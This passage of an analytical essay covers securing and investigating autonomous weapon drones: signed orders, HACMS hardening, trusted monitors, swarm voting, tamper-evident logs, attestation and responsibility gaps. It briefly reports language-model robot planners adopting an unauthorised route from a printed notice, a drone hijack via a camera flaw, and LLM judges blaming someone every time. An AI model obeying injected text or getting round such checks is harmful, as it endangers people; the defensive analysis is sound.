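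The brigade needs to sign the original order as well as the stop command. To hijack a remotely piloted aircraft, an enemy has to reproduce the pilot's controls, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* pointed out. Hijacking an autonomous weapon only requires altering its high-level instructions. In CODE, a US project that War on the Rocks describes, one person supervises a group of aircraft by telling them where to orbit or which route to follow, so a single forged instruction could redirect the whole group.

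*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes signed orders for robots that use language models to plan. A person signs a mission listing the permitted robot, actions, objects, areas and times, and a separate program checks every proposed action against the list. In the paper's example, a hospital robot carrying medicine to station 101 passes a printed notice redirecting deliveries to station 103. Going to 103 would be physically safe, but nobody has authorised it, so the program does not let text from a camera change the destination.

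In 240 trials, language models adopted an unauthorised plan 109 times, and the program rejected all 109. The trials tested plans rather than moving robots. Chepuri and Srivastava stress that a signature does not make a mission safe or well written, and that the system can fail if the robot confuses two rooms. The brigade's drone could fail in the same way if an enemy spoofed its position.

### How many people should sign

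Under two-person authorisation, the drone accepts an order only if two people have signed it. Suppose three officers hold keys, each officer is reachable 90 per cent of the time, and the enemy has a 1 per cent chance of stealing each key. Suppose also that all these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that the officers can issue an order | Chance that the enemy can forge one |
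|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

The brigade could require two signatures to attack or to enlarge the search area, but only one to stop. Someone who stole a single key could then stop the drone but not make it attack or search a larger area.

These figures no longer hold if the officers share a compromised ground station. An intruder who controls it can show them the farmland while giving them coordinates for a town to sign. The drone then receives a valid order even though every officer acted honestly. Separate signing devices with their own displays would help if the officers read the coordinates. Requiring two signatures protects against one disloyal officer, but not against two who conspire or believe the same false report.

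If the staff discover that a key has been stolen, they must tell the drones to reject it, but jamming can block that message just as it can block a recall. Keys that work for only one flight limit the damage even if the message never arrives.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear planners face the same trade-off between availability and security. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) calls their two requirements the "always-never" criteria. An arsenal must always be ready when legitimate leaders order its use, and it must never be usable by accident or by anyone else. Weapons that can launch at short notice are easier to launch by mistake, but heavy safeguards make it easier for an enemy to destroy or disable weapons before anyone can use them.

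A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. Some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock. For decades, missiles on US submarines had no such locks. Theft at sea was unlikely, radio contact with a submerged submarine was difficult, and the navy relied instead on launch procedures that involved much of the crew. In effect, it put being able to launch when ordered ahead of preventing an unauthorized launch.

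The comparison with drones is limited in two ways. First, the lock prevents use before anyone has authorised it, and according to War on the Rocks its purpose is to keep warheads safe in transit and storage. It cannot call back a missile in flight, whereas the brigade's commander needs to withdraw permission after launch. Second, the lock plays no part in choosing a target. People choose a nuclear missile's target beforehand, but an unlocked drone still has to pick out a vehicle, and an enemy can deceive it while it does.

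Nuclear weapons are also few, expensive and closely guarded. Tired soldiers near the front may handle hundreds of drones, and they will look for ways round the codes if these cause delays. Protection after capture is the part of the nuclear design that transfers best. A drone captured intact should not fly again without a new signed order.

Locks and signatures do not prevent misuse by a person entitled to give the order. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. Lindsay describes the general as essentially a hacker who fooled loyal airmen into carrying out the attack.

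### When only part of a weapon is compromised

In a partial compromise, an intruder controls only some of a weapon's components. The camera software is a likely way in, because it is complex and may come from an outside supplier. The harm depends on whether the intruder can get from there to the flight controls, the keys and the firing circuit.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has shown a video of attackers taking over a conventional quadcopter. According to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON*, they used an unpatched flaw in the video camera to break into the mission control system. They then overwrote the encryption keys that protected the pilot's commands and flew the drone back to their own base. They didn't have to break the encryption, because they could reach the keys through the hacked camera.

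Isolation is meant to prevent this. Designers divide the software into compartments that have separate memory and can communicate only through approved channels. A small program called a separation kernel enforces the divisions, so a bug in the kernel could undermine them all. Ordinary testing covers only some inputs, but engineers can reduce that risk through formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

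*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes one such kernel, seL4. Its 10,000 lines of code took two person-years to design and write, and the proof, about 480,000 lines long, took eleven more. Even a correct proof depends on its assumptions. The computer scientist John Regehr stress-tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and found 325 bugs. Some were in a compiler whose developer had proved it correct, in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware.

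Recognition software is poorly suited to such a proof, because nobody can specify exactly what a radar vehicle looks like in every picture. Designers can instead add a trusted monitor, a simple program that can override a complex one. In the brigade's drone, the recognition software would propose an attack, and the monitor would connect the firing circuit only if the drone was inside the area, time remained, permission was in force and no stop command had arrived. An intruder in the recognition software could repeatedly propose attacks but could not change those conditions.

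The monitor would need its own clock, keys and position estimate, and a direct path from the radio. If a compromised flight computer supplied the position, the monitor would enforce the limits in the wrong place. Bulusu also points out that a monitor does not prevent spoofing.

A simple monitor also could not distinguish a lorry from a radar. Someone who hacked the recognition software could therefore make the drone attack any vehicle in the area until the time limit expired or the operator intervened. The operator might see no reason to intervene if the video came through the same compromised software.

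*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) also pairs an isolated flight core with a safety monitor. The monitor treats communications as failed if it goes too long without receiving a heartbeat, a routine signal that a component is still working. In the framework, a missed target counts as a minor failure because it only makes a search less effective. Weapon designers would also have to rate the severity of false detections, because these can kill people.

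### The HACMS drone experiments

DARPA tested isolation, formal verification and monitors on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. A red team of professional attackers tried to break into the vehicles at the start and again after each phase. Fisher and colleagues report that in the early rounds the team had six weeks and was given the source code and all the design documents.

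| Aircraft | What the attackers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Source code, documents and radio contact | They took control in flight and crashed the operator's computer |
| Quadcopter with rewritten software | The same | They found no way to hack in |
| Quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter with isolated compartments | The same, plus administrator rights in the camera compartment | They could not leave the compartment or disrupt the aircraft |
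| Boeing helicopter with a verified geofence | Malware loaded during maintenance or hidden in a camera | The helicopter stayed in its permitted zone |

The third test was especially demanding because the attackers started with administrator rights, as if they had already broken in. In one trial they attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying. The helicopter was large enough to carry two pilots, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

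One of the proofs is directly relevant to stop commands. The team proved that the rebuilt quadcopter would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message and would eventually act on every genuine one that reached it. The proof sets no deadline for acting on a message and does not cover messages that never arrive. Fisher and colleagues state that jamming can block them. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that needed physical access to the aircraft.

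The red team's own account, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), is more reserved. It reports that the programme achieved unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but that vulnerabilities remained. The programme had excluded many aspects of communications security early on, and the finished systems had weaknesses there. Some users also thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

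In the failure most relevant to weapons, the red team got an aircraft to violate its geofence, the software boundary that keeps it inside a permitted area, because the specification did not match what people intuitively wanted. The team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the software poorly modeled how quickly the vehicle could slow down. A proof cannot catch such errors, since it shows only that the software meets its specification. The commander's limit on area is also a geofence, so a similar mistake could let the drone attack outside the farmland even though every proof was still valid.

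In August 2021, DARPA invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas to break into the quadcopter, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that no one succeeded. The earlier tests are stronger evidence, because the attackers had six weeks and administrator rights rather than a few days at a convention. According to DARPA, parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

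None of these tests required an aircraft to choose a target. The quadcopter could lose its camera software and stay in the air because it did not need the camera to fly. A weapon could survive the same attack, stay in its area, obey every genuine command and still strike the wrong vehicle.

### Swarms that vote

A swarm can require several drones to agree before any of them attacks, so that one compromised member cannot start an attack alone. But a compromised drone can send different messages to different members. Suppose drones A, B and C have to agree on whether the commander has ordered a stop. A sends B a message that the order is to stop, but C reports to B that A's message was to attack. B can detect that A or C sent a false message, but cannot determine which one did.

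Computer scientists call this the Byzantine agreement problem. They proved around 1980 that, without signatures, n members can tolerate f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Four drones can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and ten can tolerate three. Signatures can relax the bound because C could no longer misreport what A signed, but only if messages also arrive on time.

Jamming undermines that condition. To the other drones, a jammed drone looks the same as a compromised one that stays silent, so a swarm of ten designed to tolerate up to three faulty members cannot require more than seven votes. Seven votes are enough to prevent contradictory decisions, because any two groups of seven share at least four members. At most three of those are compromised, so at least one is not and will not vote for both decisions.

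If jamming leaves only six drones in contact, the swarm cannot decide. Lowering the requirement to six votes would let it decide again, but two groups of six may share only two members. If both shared members are compromised, one group could vote to attack while the other votes to stop.

A shared software flaw also undermines the bound because it makes it unlikely that only a few drones will be faulty. Suppose the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of compromising each of the ten drones. If the attempts are independent, the enemy will compromise four or more about 1.3 per cent of the time. If one attack works on all ten because they run the same software, the enemy will compromise all ten 10 per cent of the time, leaving no uncompromised drones to outvote the others.

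Voting does not protect against a good decoy either. Ten honest drones looking at the same plywood radar can agree unanimously to attack it.

### One flaw in every weapon

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do after it goes wrong and before someone corrects it. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while a Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A reusable autonomous drone could carry several missiles. The same fault in target recognition would probably do least harm in the HARM and most in the drone. Identical weapons are likely to share a flaw, so an army must also add up the damage potential of all those operating at once. The extreme case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

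People tend to make different mistakes from one another. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake, and thinks a soldier ordered by radio to attack friendly forces might well dismiss the order as an enemy trick. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are part of the evidence. They accounted for 2 of the system's 11 engagements in that war, but the crews halted the system before it destroyed more aircraft.

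The argument holds even if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes on average. Suppose that 100 weapons that need human approval each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making a wrong attack on any given day. The army can expect about one wrong attack a day and hardly ever more than five. Now suppose that 100 autonomous weapons make no individual mistakes, but a shared flaw misdirects them all on 0.5 per cent of days. The average falls to half a wrong attack a day, but the attacks come a hundred at a time, about twice a year.

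Cutting an autonomous weapon's communications link makes a break-in somewhat less likely but could make its consequences far worse. Scharre argues that malware can still get in during maintenance, for example on a memory stick, and that nobody could then recall the weapon.

An army could also use more varied software. Lindsay notes that varied systems are harder to attack than a technical monoculture, but much harder to integrate. With two independently written versions of the drone's software, the brigade could ground half its fleet and keep flying the rest. But it would have twice as much software to test and repair, and both versions might still contain the same purchased component.

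Scharre's contrast between people and machines may also be too sharp, since three groups of Patriot operators made the same mistake about the Navy jet. Software also partly enforces the requirement for human approval, so a semi-autonomous weapon may attack without that approval if an intruder can reach the firing circuit. Human diversity therefore protects a fleet only if the approvers have independent information and the weapon cannot fire without them. The HACMS results suggest that engineers can build the necessary isolation, at least against remote attackers.

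The brigade can also limit how many weapons a flaw affects at once. It could update ten drones, fly them for a week and only then update the other ninety. This would expose flaws that appear in ordinary use, but not hostile code that stays inactive until an enemy sends a signal. To contain such code, the brigade needs to limit how many drones with the same software fly at once. If the limit is twenty and each drone carries one warhead, a shared flaw can cause at most twenty wrong attacks, provided the crews notice it before launching more.

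## Records and evidence after an attack

To notice a shared flaw before launching more drones, the brigade has to find out why the first one went wrong. Suppose again that the drone has hit a grain lorry. The cause could be an operator's mistake, a jammed stop command, a spoofed position or a hacked program, and the wreck could look the same in each case. Investigators need records to tell these causes apart, but many of those records were stored on the drone, which has blown up.

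### What an inquiry needs

| Question | Useful records | Where they are | After a one-way attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the attack? | Signed order, login records | Control station, headquarters | They survive |
| What did the weapon sense? | Original images, satellite signals, motion data | Weapon, with compressed video at the station | Usually only the video survives |
| Which software and recognition model ran? | Installed files, update history | Weapon, maintenance depot | Only the depot's records survive |
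| Which commands arrived? | Commands sent and commands received | Station for the first, weapon for the second | Only the list of commands sent survives, plus any receipts from the drone |
| Which warnings did the operator see? | Screen recording, alarm log | Control station | They survive |

A drone that lands safely can hold a lot of evidence. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) describes the Pixhawk, a flight controller that saves sensor readings, vehicle status and control inputs to a removable memory card because the files are too large for its built-in memory. Investigators used the card to reconstruct the path of a flight lasting less than two and a half minutes. But in *Organizational and Socio-Technical Challenges in UAV Incidents* (2026), practitioners say that many drones costing about $50 hold no flight data.

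*Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021) points out that responders who recover a drone may never find its control station, and that it may be unclear who issued a command.

The station's log and the drone's log are most useful together. If the station sent a stop command and the drone's log doesn't contain it, something probably blocked it. If the drone received a stop command that the station never sent, somebody may have stolen a key. If both logs contain the command and the drone attacked anyway, the likely fault is in the drone's software. The drone can send a short signed receipt for each command before it explodes. But jamming may block the receipt too, so a missing receipt doesn't prove that the command failed to arrive.

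Investigators also need to know why the weapon chose its target. *Autonomous Systems* (Williams and Scharre), a volume for NATO policymakers, includes a proposal by Tom Keeley for tracing a system's internal algorithms so that people can audit its decisions. With trained recognition software, the practical approach is to rerun the same model on the original image, but even this may not reproduce the result exactly. In *Audita*, a paper on an auditing system for robot fleets, Du and Chen (2026) note that running several computations at once can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore the last digits of the result. A vehicle that barely met the drone's threshold for attack might therefore fall slightly below it when investigators rerun the model.

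### A log that reveals tampering

A tamper-evident record is a log designed to let investigators detect later changes. It relies on a cryptographic digest, a short string that a computer calculates from the data. Changing a single letter of the data produces a very different digest, and there is no practical way to find other data with the same digest.

Each time the drone writes an entry, its computer includes the digest of the previous entry. It then calculates a digest of the new entry and sends that digest to a machine elsewhere. Here is a log with three entries, with made-up digests shortened to four characters:

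| Entry | Content | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:24:05 Vehicle recognised | 0000 | 4f1a |
| 2 | 10:24:19 Stop command received | 4f1a | c83e |
| 3 | 10:24:33 Final dive | c83e | 91d7 |

Suppose the warhead fails to explode and the log survives. A technician changes entry 2 to "No command received" to hide that the software ignored a stop command. The digest of entry 2 is now 2b60, but entry 3 still contains the old digest, c83e, so a simple check finds the mismatch.

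A more careful forger would also copy 2b60 into entry 3. This changes the digest of entry 3 from 91d7 to e5a9, and the forged log is consistent throughout. Investigators can detect the forgery only because the drone had already sent 91d7 to another machine. *Traceable World State* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own robot log, where an attacker who replaces the entire log and every outside checkpoint can create a new chain that passes the check.

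The outside machine that holds a copy of the log should belong to someone with no stake in the result. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an Amazon logging service that protects its logs with digests but requires users to trust Amazon, which they can't safely do if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Similarly, if the brigade keeps both the log and the outside copy, it can rewrite both. An inspector outside the chain of command could keep the copy instead.

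Jamming creates another opening. If 4f1a was the last digest to get through, a forger can rewrite entries 2 and 3 without contradicting anything on the ground. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a method that prevents most of this. The logging machine uses a secret key to authenticate each entry, then replaces the key and destroys the old one:

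next key = digest of current key.

A trusted machine stores the first key and can calculate all the later ones. An intruder who takes over the drone after entry 3 finds only the fourth key and cannot calculate the earlier keys from it, so they cannot forge entry 2 even if no digest left the drone. Whoever holds the first key could forge every entry, which is another reason not to leave it with the brigade.

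The intruder can still delete entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the trusted machine would detect the deletion, because a finished log has to end with a closing entry that the intruder cannot forge. But a drone that explodes in a one-way attack never writes a closing entry, so its log breaks off even if nobody has tampered with it. Investigators therefore cannot distinguish a deleted ending from one that the drone had no time to write, unless a digest of later entries had already reached the ground.

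Digests use very little of the link's capacity. Sending 32 bytes every second for forty minutes adds up to about 77 kilobytes, less than many photographs. But nobody can reconstruct an entry from its digest. If the drone explodes with the only copy of entry 2, investigators will know that the entry existed but not what it contained. When the link is poor, the drone should also send the most important entries as short text, including its position, what it recognised and which commands it received.

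Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines store one another's digests. Drones that fly together could do this and also exchange short log entries, so that a drone that returns brings back evidence about one that did not.

### What an intact log leaves open

A tamper-evident log can still contain false data. If a spoofer shifts the drone's reported position by 20 kilometres, the log will place the drone over the approved farmland throughout, and every digest will match. The crater would be 20 kilometres from the last logged position, which would expose the error. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes MAYDAY, a method for investigating drone crashes that combines flight data and software logs with the physics of the aircraft's movement. Investigators could use similar comparisons to estimate when the position data went wrong, provided that enough of the data reached the ground.

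Compromise is harder to deal with because an intruder who controls the logging computer can make it record and sign anything. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect entries made after that point. Earlier entries remain reliable, but investigators have to work out which ones those are, and Crosby and Wallach note in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that nobody knows when the logger became malicious.

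The enemy may also reach the wreck first. Ukraine recovered an undamaged Geran-3, a Russian jet-powered strike drone, with its camera and live-link equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine recovers Russia’s undamaged Geran-3 jet kamikaze drone*. Encryption and changing keys could stop an enemy from reading or forging the earlier entries in a captured log, but not from keeping or destroying the log.

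Self-destruction keeps a drone's wreck out of enemy hands, but investigators lose it too. *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents* (Dumitrescu, 2026) describes a planned protocol under which Ukraine would tell Romania when it lost control of drones and would program them to explode. The explosions would presumably destroy any records on board, so Ukraine's prompt notice to Romania would become more important as evidence.

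Wreckage can be good evidence of what a weapon was and who made it, even without a log. On 29 May 2026 a drone hit a block of flats in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people. According to Euromaidan Press' *Romania’s forensic report confirms the Galați drone was a Russian Geran-2* (2026), specialists found the model's name in Cyrillic on a fragment, and the engine, electronics and fuel matched those of earlier Russian drones. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU shows wreckage of ‘Geran’ drone* reports that investigators identified the same model from pieces of fuselage and engine after a strike on a Kyiv monastery in June.

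This kind of technical attribution is much less useful for establishing why the weapon hit what it did. Ukraine's president called the Galați strike a deliberate message from Moscow, but a drone that Russia aimed at the building could leave the same fragments as one that interference had diverted from a target in Ukraine.

### Proving which software was running

Remote attestation lets one machine prove to another which software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general method. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. In the brigade's drone, a small protected component would calculate digests of the flight software and the recognition model, sign them with a key that the rest of the drone cannot reach, and send them to a verifier. The verifier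 would compare them with the digests of the approved versions, and the crew would launch only if they matched.

The protected component has to start from something trustworthy. In one arrangement, code in read-only memory checks the program that starts the computer, and that program checks the operating system before running it.

A signed result from just before launch would be valuable to an inquiry, because it stays on the ground and identifies the exact version. But it doesn't show that the version was any good. If somebody poisoned the recognition model during training and the army then approved it, the model will still pass the check. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtains the signing key can forge the evidence. Sharifi and colleagues add that an attacker might replay an old valid result, and that managing keys and verifiers for large numbers of small drones may be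 difficult.

A result also becomes less informative as it ages. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (2025) gives an example in which device A passes its check, but an intruder compromises it before device B, which is delayed, completes its own. When B passes, the verifier wrongly concludes that both devices are clean. An army that checks the drones in a swarm one after another could make the same mistake.

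Malware can erase itself before the next check of a device's software. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) presents a method that reveals such a temporary change at the next check, but a drone on a one-way attack may never be checked again.

Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied the effect of ageing evidence in a civilian setting. An emergency vehicle approaches a junction and asks a roadside computer for a green light. The computer may agree only if the evidence about its own software is sound and recent enough, and if it can decide before the vehicle arrives. The team combined real security hardware with a simulated vehicle. In a model that left out the security checks, the request was allowed at every combination of speed, distance and evidence age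 they considered. When the measured behaviour of the hardware was included, the request was allowed in only three-quarters of those combinations. Every refusal was due to old evidence rather than a slow decision.

That last result partly follows from the team's rule, which rejects evidence older than the time the vehicle has left. They point out that this rule can hide delays, and it could mislead an inquiry into a jammed drone. Suppose the drone needs a decision within 30 seconds and rejects evidence more than 30 seconds old. If jamming delays the decision to 35 seconds, any evidence from before the request is at least 35 seconds old too. The log then records old evidence as the reason for refusal, and investigators may look for a fault in the attestation system when the cause was jamming. If the age limit were 60 seconds, evidence that was 10 seconds old at the time of the request would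 still be within the limit, and the log would correctly record that the decision was late.

### Robots that plan with language models

Attribution is harder when a language model plans a robot's actions, because investigators have more possible causes to consider. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyses threats to such a ground robot. In that system, a nearby server sends the operator's instructions and a description of the scene to a language model in the cloud, then turns the model's plan into commands and radios them to the robot.

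The team examined six points where data enters or leaves the server or the robot. It found that someone could later deny having sent or done something at every point, in each case because the system had no tamper-evident logs anywhere. After an accident, investigators could not trace an unsafe action to a particular instruction, plan, sensor input or act of tampering on the network.

The team analysed a design and left tests on a physical robot to future work. The missing logs are a feature of the design they modelled, so the analysis doesn't show how many real robots lack such logs. It also excludes attackers with the capabilities of a state, which an army has to expect.

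Adding logs to the server and the robot would still leave weaknesses in the evidence. In this design, the language model can query an outside service while planning, and the server has no record of the query. An attacker with physical access could also insert a device between the camera and the computer that alters pictures before any software receives them, so that a signed log would preserve the altered pictures.

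A complete log would have to cover planning as well as commands. *KYA* (2026), a system for auditing AI agents, stores prompts and responses, messages between agents, the exact details of each tool they use, and any human decisions to approve an action.

Du and Chen go further with a system in which each person or machine signs its commands and cites the messages that prompted them. The manufacturer, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same digest of the record, so none of them can secretly rewrite it. If someone deletes a message, the record still shows that it is missing and who wrote it. After an incident, the system reruns events without particular commands to test whether the harm would still have happened.

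In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the system never blamed anyone. Language models that judged the same incidents named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. But the system assumes that nobody steals a key and that all influence passes through recorded messages. Decoys and false satellite signals violate the second assumption. The system also needs a standard for each party's duties, and changing only that standard reversed findings of fault in about 70 per cent of cases. People can therefore still disagree about who was at fault even when good records establish what happened.

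### When operators blame the enemy

Anyone who has made a mistake with a weapon has a reason to blame enemy interference. The excuse is plausible because jamming and spoofing are common in war, and hard to check because the weapon's owner usually holds most of the evidence.

On 5 June 2026 a naval drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța. Ukraine said that Russian electronic warfare had disrupted one of its naval drones and caused it to drift towards the Romanian coast (Popescu, 2026, *Constanța drone explosion*). The Russian embassy replied that the drone was Ukrainian and denied Russian involvement (Popescu, 2026, *Russian Embassy disputes responsibility for Constanța Port drone explosion, points to Ukraine*). The two governments agreed on whose drone it was but not on why it had ended up in the port.

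*Romania expects Ukraine to explain June 5 naval drone incident* (Romania Insider, 2026) reports that Romania sent Ukraine 14 questions. Ukraine confirmed in its answer that it had lost control of four drones the day before the explosion and said it suspected Russian electronic warfare, according to *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Popescu, 2026).

Ukraine's explanation may well be true. It lost four drones together, as one would expect from jamming, but a software fault common to all four could have had the same result. Nearby ships and aircraft may have recorded interference that would help decide between the two. Ukraine's navy said it had given Romanian naval authorities information about the drone, so Romania's records should show when Ukraine reported the problem. A report made before the explosion would be more convincing than an explanation given afterwards.

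Proof that there was jamming in the area may be weaker support than it seems. Suppose an investigator initially thinks that an operator's claim of jamming is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, other receivers nearby will have detected the jamming. If it is false, they may have detected some anyway, because jamming is common in the area. Once the receivers confirm that there was jamming,

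chance that the claim is true = 1 ÷ (1 + share of the time that jamming is present anyway).

In a quiet area with jamming 5 per cent of the time, confirmation of jamming raises the chance that the claim is true from 50 to 95 per cent. Near a front line with jamming 80 per cent of the time, it raises the chance only to 56 per cent. If the receivers detected nothing, the claim is probably false in either place, though they might have missed a narrow beam aimed at the drone.

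Hacking is the hardest excuse to test. A skilled intruder would leave a clean log, so an operator can argue that a clean log does not rule out hacking. Investigators can check the pre-launch attestation result and examine other drones with the same software, which may have the same flaw or hostile code. They can also check whether the brigade kept flying its remaining drones without an inspection, which a commander who really believed an enemy had hacked the drones would be unlikely to do.

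### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Armies often keep secret the evidence that could disprove a false excuse, and they have good reasons to do so. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation evidence can reveal that a device runs weak firmware, which helps attackers choose their method. They recommend keeping the rules for judging that evidence confidential too. Publishing the log of a successful spoofing attack could also show the enemy how large an error the drone's checks missed.

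A government can give the same reasons for hiding an ordinary mistake. The US Air Force has been secretive about the stealth drone it lost in Iran, for example, so outsiders cannot check its account.

Digests allow some scrutiny of a log that an army does not publish. Immediately after an incident, the army could give an outside body the log's final digest, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If judges or inspectors with security clearance saw the log a year later, they could use the digest to check that nobody had altered the log since the handover.

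Schneier and Kelsey's design also allows partial access. The system encrypts each entry with its own key, and the trusted machine can release keys for some types of entry but not others. An inspector could then read the commands and warnings without seeing the sensor data, and could verify the whole chain without being able to change it. The inspector would know how many entries stayed locked, but the army could still withhold the keys to those that recorded its mistake.

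## Who answers when the enemy's deception causes the harm

Suppose the brigade later sends a drone to hunt tanks over the same farmland, and it destroys a bus carrying farm workers. This time the records are complete and both sides accept them. An enemy soldier had fixed a printed pattern to the roof of the bus, which made the recognition software label the bus a tank. Printed patterns have done poorly in realistic tests, but this one worked. Even with the facts agreed, people can still disagree about who should answer for the attack.

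The argument that nobody should goes like this:

1. A person answers for a harm only if they could foresee it and had control over what caused it.
2. The commander could not foresee that the software would take a bus for a tank, and did not control which vehicle it chose.
3. The enemy soldier did not launch the drone, so the attack was not the soldier's.
4. A machine cannot answer for anything.
5. So nobody answers for the farm workers' deaths.

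Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Most of them discuss weapons that go wrong without enemy interference, so the step about the enemy soldier is an addition to their argument, and it is the weakest step.

### Whether the commander lacked foresight and control

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes the best-known version of the argument, that an army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly be blamed for the deaths it causes. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers could not predict what the aircraft would do after learning from experience, the commander did not control its choice, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer.

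That example is a poor match for the bus case. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and that the aircraft had reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. The drone killed farm workers because it mislabelled a bus, not for reasons of its own. Where a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can fully predict it, Sparrow concedes that the case may be close enough to artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that the shell will land elsewhere and is responsible if it does.

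*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Sparrow's own example. The commander chose to switch the weapon on, which is a form of control, and knew that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes, which is a form of foresight. But that isn't enough to blame the commander for whatever the weapon does. Anyone who starts a car knows that cars sometimes kill people, but we don't blame drivers for every death they cause. We ask how likely the harm was and what the driver did to prevent it.

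Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to find out what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its behaviour, but she is plainly to blame. A responsibility gap can therefore open only where everyone involved took reasonable care, and Königs thinks that those who believe in such gaps have yet to describe a case like that clearly.

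The commander's position then depends on what the staff knew. They could not have foreseen this particular pattern, but they could have foreseen that an enemy under attack from camera-guided drones would try to fool the cameras. They took care if they tested the software against known tricks and kept the drones away from busy roads, but not if they read a report of painted vehicles and launched anyway. If the same drones fly again unchanged the morning after the bus incident, nobody can claim that the deception was unforeseeable.

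Königs adds that any remaining gaps need not worry us much. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already means that it is a problem.

### When an accident has an author

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that nobody may be to blame for some deaths. They compare weapons with bridges, which engineers must build to a standard of reliability that Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level. If a bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being at fault, because building it stronger would have been a poor use of money. Likewise, a weapon could meet a proper standard and still occasionally kill a civilian.

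They set two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. An enemy who uses deception makes the first condition harder to meet than it looks. Suppose human crews kill 2 civilians for every 100 enemy soldiers, whether or not the enemy puts patterns on vehicles. The drones kill 1 when there is no deception and 7 when there is. If a third of the fighting involves deception, the drones' average is

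2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 7 = 3.

On a test range, the autonomous weapons look twice as safe as the crews, but in the war they cause 3 deaths to the crews' 2.

Simpson and Müller say nobody is to blame when a system fails in conditions beyond its tolerance level, but in brackets they exclude anyone who created those conditions. That exception matters a great deal here because, unlike a flood, the pattern on the bus was someone's deliberate work. That person made the software fail, even if the commander, the operator and the engineers did everything anyone could ask of them.

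*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, suggests that someone of sufficiently high standing could fill the gap by accepting "blank check" responsibility for whatever a weapon does. This meets Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, since the officer has volunteered. It works less well for deception, because a general's promise to take the blame for every bus the weapon hits gives the enemy a reason to put deceptive patterns on more buses.

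### The objection from older weapons

Armies were misdirecting each other's weapons long before machine learning. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, gives the example of false intelligence reports that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from the real targets, not to destroy English homes. Smoke can similarly divert a laser-guided bomb, which may then land in a field or on a house.

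The traditional answer is that a bomb that misses because the enemy misdirected it is still an attack by the side that dropped it. If that answer also covers the bus, the case creates no new gap in accountability.

Kwik, the legal researcher who imagined the toy turtles, thinks two things have changed. People often cannot see what is deceiving the software, so even a careful army may be unable to react in time. The deceiver can also influence the result much more precisely, since a pattern on a bus can direct a weapon to that bus, whereas smoke just spoils a bomb's aim. The wartime example shows that this difference is one of degree, though a large one, because false reports can also steer bombs towards particular streets. Even so, the traditional answer always assigned the deceiver a little too little responsibility.

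### What the law asks of each side

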